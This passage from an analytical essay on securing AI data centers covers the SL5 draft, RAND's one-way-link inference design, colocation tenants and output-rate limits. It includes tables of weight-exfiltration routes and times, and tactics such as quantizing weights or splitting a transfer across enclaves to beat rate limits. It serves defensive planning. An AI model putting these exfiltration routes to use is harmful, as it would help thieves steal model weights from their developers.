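The evidence on sabotage is more specific. One operator estimated that he could spend less than $20,000 to destroy a key component of a facility that had cost about $2 billion. When the team asked the site's security lead how long repairs would take, he answered, "A year? Six months at least." The security lead's estimate is probably the more reliable of the two, because he knew the site and had little reason to exaggerate its weakness to visitors. The brothers also told TIME about an attempted attack on a component at another data center that would have shut the center down for months, but they did not name the company or the component.

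None of this shows that a thief could get the weights, because destroying a cooling system stops the computers without revealing anything stored on them. Quoting the $20,000 figure as evidence that states can easily steal models confuses sabotage with theft.

### Neighbours in a shared building

A colocation data center rents racks to several companies, which share its power, cooling and network connections. According to an article quoted by Drudge Retort, a news aggregator, an American company could be training its best models inches from a Chinese tenant that Beijing can compel to help its intelligence services. Tenants and short-term contractors constantly replace servers, and any of them could plant a device or swap a component.

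In the attack-cost model, renting a rack lowers *e*, the cost of getting a person or device to the hardware. The tenant has a legitimate reason to bring in electronics and can return as often as he likes. He also has power and a network connection for a receiver, so a transmitter hidden in a neighbour's rack would need a range of only a few metres. A higher fence wouldn't keep the tenant out, and shielding the outside of the building wouldn't block the signal, because both devices would be inside. Locked cages, shielded racks and escorts might help.

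There is no public case of a tenant stealing model weights from a neighbour, so the argument here is only that tenants have the opportunity. According to the same article, colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centers but only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. A frontier training cluster can fill a building of its own, so the copies most at risk are probably smaller ones that developers or their customers run in rented space to answer requests. A developer can remove the problem by renting a whole building, or reduce it by renting a separate hall.

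IAPS, whose study drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, expects energy and permitting constraints to push many AI data centers outside the West, where they will be especially vulnerable. It names emissions, tampered hardware and the removal of weights as neglected dangers. But it chose them partly because several companies share responsibility for preventing them, and it left out most ordinary cybersecurity. A developer can therefore use the study to find gaps in its building plans, but the study doesn't show that those gaps are more dangerous than bad software.

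### The SL5 draft's network, from the outside in

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues divides a site into Red Zones, which hold every machine with a network path to protected information, and Black Zones, which have no such path. A Red Zone can be an office in San Francisco as well as a server hall. It must follow the ICD 705 rules for secure rooms, with shielding, vestibules and two authorised people present. A developer may put further layers around it, such as perimeter fencing.

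Take a researcher who wants to test a new way of training a model:

1. She enters the Red Zone through a vestibule and uses a wired computer on the isolated network.
2. Any data she needs from outside goes first to a physically separate staging area, where software screens it for hidden attacks and people review whatever the software flags.
3. She can run experiments on less sensitive models in the wider isolated network. If her code needs direct access to the protected weights, other staff have to test it and sign it cryptographically before it enters the weight enclave. Nobody can write and run code interactively inside the enclave.
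4. The enclave sends her the results through a link with a hardware limit on outgoing data.

The enclave's racks have their own radio shielding. Each enclave has to fit inside one facility and can't have a direct network connection to another. Traffic between sites on the wider network passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic. Cables carrying enclave traffic beyond the Red Zone need hardened, alarmed conduits even when the traffic is encrypted, whereas the usual government rules require this only for unencrypted traffic.

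These restrictions would stop many publicly documented theft routes, including stolen passwords and uploads to personal accounts. The design is weaker against attacks hidden in approved training data, because detecting them reliably is still an open question in the draft.

### How an output-rate limit moves the theft to the door

The draft doesn't set a figure for the output-rate limit. The table shows how long a thief would need to remove two terabytes of weights at several possible rates, if he could use the whole link.

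| Way out | Rate | Time for two terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast network link | 10 gigabits per second | About 27 minutes |
| Limited link | 1 megabyte per second | 23 days |
| Strictly limited link | 100 kilobytes per second | 231 days |
| Portable drive | 1 gigabyte per second while copying | 33 minutes, plus the walk out |

A technician who needed an hour to fill a drive and leave the building would move the weights more than 5,000 times as fast as the link with the strictest limit in the table. Before the developer imposed that limit, stealing the weights over the network took about as long as carrying them out on a drive and was much safer for the thief. Afterwards, the thief would have to wait most of a year or find someone to carry the drive. A strict limit therefore makes carrying out a drive the easiest route, which makes exit searches more valuable.

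The limit also has to allow legitimate work. A token of text takes roughly four bytes, so 100 kilobytes per second carries about 25,000 tokens per second. If each user or AI agent receives 50 tokens a second, the link can serve 500 of them at once. That might suit a small research group, but not a public service with millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or by moving systems that use a lot of data inside it.

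A thief could cut the transfer from 231 days to 58 by storing each weight in four bits instead of 16, though this would degrade the model somewhat. If he also controlled four enclaves, each with its own limit, he could take a quarter of the file from each and finish in about two weeks. A developer therefore has to base its limit on the smallest version worth stealing and on the combined output of all its enclaves. But a thief who could use only a tenth of one enclave's outgoing traffic without being noticed would need ten times as long.

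The limit on outgoing data has to cover every connection. IAPS points out that weights could leave through the management network, which administrators use to control servers, as well as the main one. Each server has a small management chip that keeps working when the server is off. Harris and Harris report that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of these chips. If the management network had a separate, faster exit, a tampered chip might let a thief get around the limit.

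Under the draft, transfers too large for the link have to travel on encrypted drives, which creates another way for weights to leave. At least one machine in each enclave needs a working port, and guards will regularly see drives leave, so they can't treat every drive as evidence of theft. The developer would need to register each drive, check that it matches an approved transfer, and search people for unregistered drives. The draft also requires two people to authorise operations on protected weights.

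### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a site that would run finished models for users (inference) but would not train them. RAND divides the system into separate parts and connects them with data diodes, links that can physically carry data in only one direction. One example is an optical fibre with a laser at one end and only a light detector at the other.

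In a simple version, a request would enter through one diode, which lets data travel only inward, and a small, purpose-built circuit would check that the request has the permitted form. The model would then produce an answer in a part of the system that users can't reach directly, and the answer would leave through a second diode. A hacker who sent a malicious request couldn't extract anything through the incoming link, but malicious code inside could hide pieces of the weights in the outgoing answers. A diode doesn't limit how much data passes through it, so such a site would still need to cap or check its output.

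RAND also calls for formal verification of the critical components and of the rules by which the separate parts communicate. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification for every possible input, so it is more reliable than testing, which can only try some inputs. It doesn't prove that the factory built the design faithfully, or that the specification ruled out every way of leaking data. Keeping the components small, as RAND proposes, makes both the proof and the inspection easier.

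RAND says that developers could build such sites today with proven technology, whereas Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether suitable accelerators will arrive by 2028 or 2029. Much of this difference is probably due to scope. RAND's site would run fixed software with limited connections, so it wouldn't need to accommodate researchers who keep changing the code. RAND accepts that these limits make the site unsuitable for general use and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also calls for detailed design and prototypes, so its claim that the technology is ready hasn't yet been tested by an attack on a working site.

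| Route | Protection in the designs | What a thief could still try |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Air gap in the SL5 draft; one-way links in RAND's design | Hiding an attack in approved data or requests |
| Software supplier | Tested and signed code in the draft; fixed software in RAND's design | Corrupting the people or tools that approve the code |
| Hardware supplier | X-ray and electrical inspection in the draft; small, verifiable components in RAND's design | A backdoor inside a complex commercial chip |
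| Insider or technician | Two-person rule and escorts in the draft; restricted physical access in both | Recruiting both people; swapping a courier's drive |
| Break-in | Vestibules, sensors and guards in the draft | Disabling the alarms over a network |
| Emissions | Shielded rooms and racks in the draft | Finding a badly sealed duct or cable opening |
| Another copy | No protection for copies outside the secure site | Stealing from a training cluster, laptop or customer |

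The problem in the last row could defeat either design. If a developer ran a finished model in RAND's data center but left the training copy on an ordinary cluster, a thief would have no reason to attack the secure site.

### When a hacker can open the door

The physical protections in these designs partly depend on computers, including the controllers that operate the vestibules. The attack-cost examples included a hacker who issued a valid badge or silenced a sensor. Such attacks are easiest if these systems share a network with ordinary offices, in which case the guards would rely on equipment that depends on the network they are protecting.

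Building systems can also give people a reason to break security rules. Harris and Harris warn that the controllers for power and cooling are an underappreciated way in. A hacker who overheated a server hall could cause an emergency that brought in outside repair crews. The special forces team's question about fire alarms may reflect a similar worry, although Harris and Harris redacted the explanation. A false fire alarm could unlock the exit doors and send everyone outside, including the two people assigned to watch each other.

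So physical security depends partly on the network security it is supposed to support. A developer can reduce this dependence by putting door controls and alarms on a separate, isolated network. It can send camera footage through a data diode to a recorder that nobody on the camera network can alter. Guards can check faces against a list that doesn't come from the badge database, and count people after an evacuation. These measures are fairly cheap, and most would work in an existing building.

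Defenders of site hardening could emphasize more that a hacker can't switch off walls, shielding or distance. But people still need to enter and leave the site, and a technician could carry out a drive containing the weights.

### What has to come first

Harris and Harris say that several teams were studying whether operators could retrofit existing data centers to resist a state, and had tentatively concluded that they could not. Harris and Harris don't name the teams or give the teams' reasoning. Edouard Harris went further in TIME, warning that dozens of sites could become "essentially stranded assets." IAPS makes the weaker claim that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes necessary.

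The brothers' best argument is that protection against eavesdropping on emissions may require a minimum distance between servers and air ducts, and space between the servers and both the inner and outer walls. An operator can't easily create that space in a finished hall full of equipment. However, *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines adding such defenses to a finished data center. Its purpose is to help outsiders check which models a data center is running, so it doesn't show that a retrofit would meet SL5.

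| Decide before | Measures | Why waiting is costly |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a site | Friendly country; distance from roads and neighbours; no unknown tenants | The developer would have to move |
| Pouring concrete | Room shielding; space around servers; separate ducts and power; hardened cable routes; trusted builders | Changes would mean emptying or rebuilding halls |
| Ordering equipment | Secure accelerators; trusted management chips; fewer parts from hostile countries | Replacements can take years to arrive |
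| Moving in the weights | Searches, escorts and device sweeps; disabled ports; isolated alarms; the output-rate limit | A developer can add these to a working site, but a theft may come first |

Nearly all the measures that would stop the bribed technician are in the last row, so a developer that can't rebuild its data halls can still greatly improve its physical protection, even if it never reaches SL5.

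The difficulty of retrofitting also depends on the size of the secure area. The 25 H100 chips needed to hold a two-terabyte model would fit in a few racks, and a developer could build a shielded room for several copies inside an existing building. The claim that retrofitting is impossible is far more plausible for a training cluster with hundreds of thousands of chips. Harris and Harris themselves recommend starting with prototypes as small as eight GPUs, so that friendly attackers can find the mistakes before anyone repeats them across a campus.

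The brothers report that data center construction can take well over a year. An expert who works with frontier developers told them that SL4 alone would take at least 18 months to two years. A developer unsure whether it will need SL5 could leave extra space around the servers and separate the ducts now, then add shielding if its other defences become good enough for the shielding to be useful. This would cost less than building a complete secure facility, and the developer would not have to make the most difficult changes later.

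A company would have to make these choices without a finished standard. IAPS found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centers and recommended that NIST develop one. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a public draft from July, examines threats and gaps and offers basic recommendations. A company building this autumn can use the draft as guidance but can't yet certify a data center against it.

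### How much hardening sabotage can justify

Data centers need protection against disruption as well as theft. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls continuity of computing a national security priority, because government and defence systems increasingly depend on AI hosted in them. Strikes on Gulf data centers in March 2026 showed that the threat of physical attack is real. A former Pentagon official, quoted in AlterNet's *Ex-Pentagon official warns of national security risks from industry Trump won't regulate*, cited Iran's bombing of data centers in the Middle East and warned that one strike could completely disable a system that relied on a single site.

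The cheapest protection is easy to justify. Harris and Harris estimate that blocking the $20,000 attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. If a $2 billion site has a useful life of five years, six months offline wastes about $200 million of its value. A $300,000 fix would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of that outage by 0.15 percentage points, even if it never prevented a theft.

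Expensive construction is harder to justify this way. To pay for itself, a $100 million programme would have to lower the chance of the same outage by 50 percentage points, but the chance of a theft that would cost $2 billion by only five. The comparison changes if an outage would also disable a military or emergency service, because the country would then lose far more than the developer. That would be a good reason for the government to share the cost.

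Theft and sabotage also call for partly different measures. Guards, distance and careful checks on deliveries help against both. Radio shielding and exit searches do little against a drone, and spare transformers and blast walls do little to keep a technician from copying the weights to a drive. Fences and guards can't stop a missile, so a company can prepare for one mainly by spreading its computing across several sites. Each site that runs the model needs its own copy of the weights, which can make theft easier unless the developer secures all the sites equally well. An encrypted backup in a vault avoids some of this risk, but it can't keep a service running.

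Harris and Harris argue that sabotage can also lead to theft. If a state destroyed a developer's secure data center, the developer might move its work to an ordinary one, where the weights would be easier to steal. They conclude that a developer in a race can't protect its weights without protecting the building from destruction. A second secure site would also solve the problem, as would pausing work until repairs were complete. Harris and Harris accept that their argument fails if the developer isn't racing anyone, because it could then wait. A company that believed a competitor was six months behind might find it very hard to leave its best model switched off for a year.
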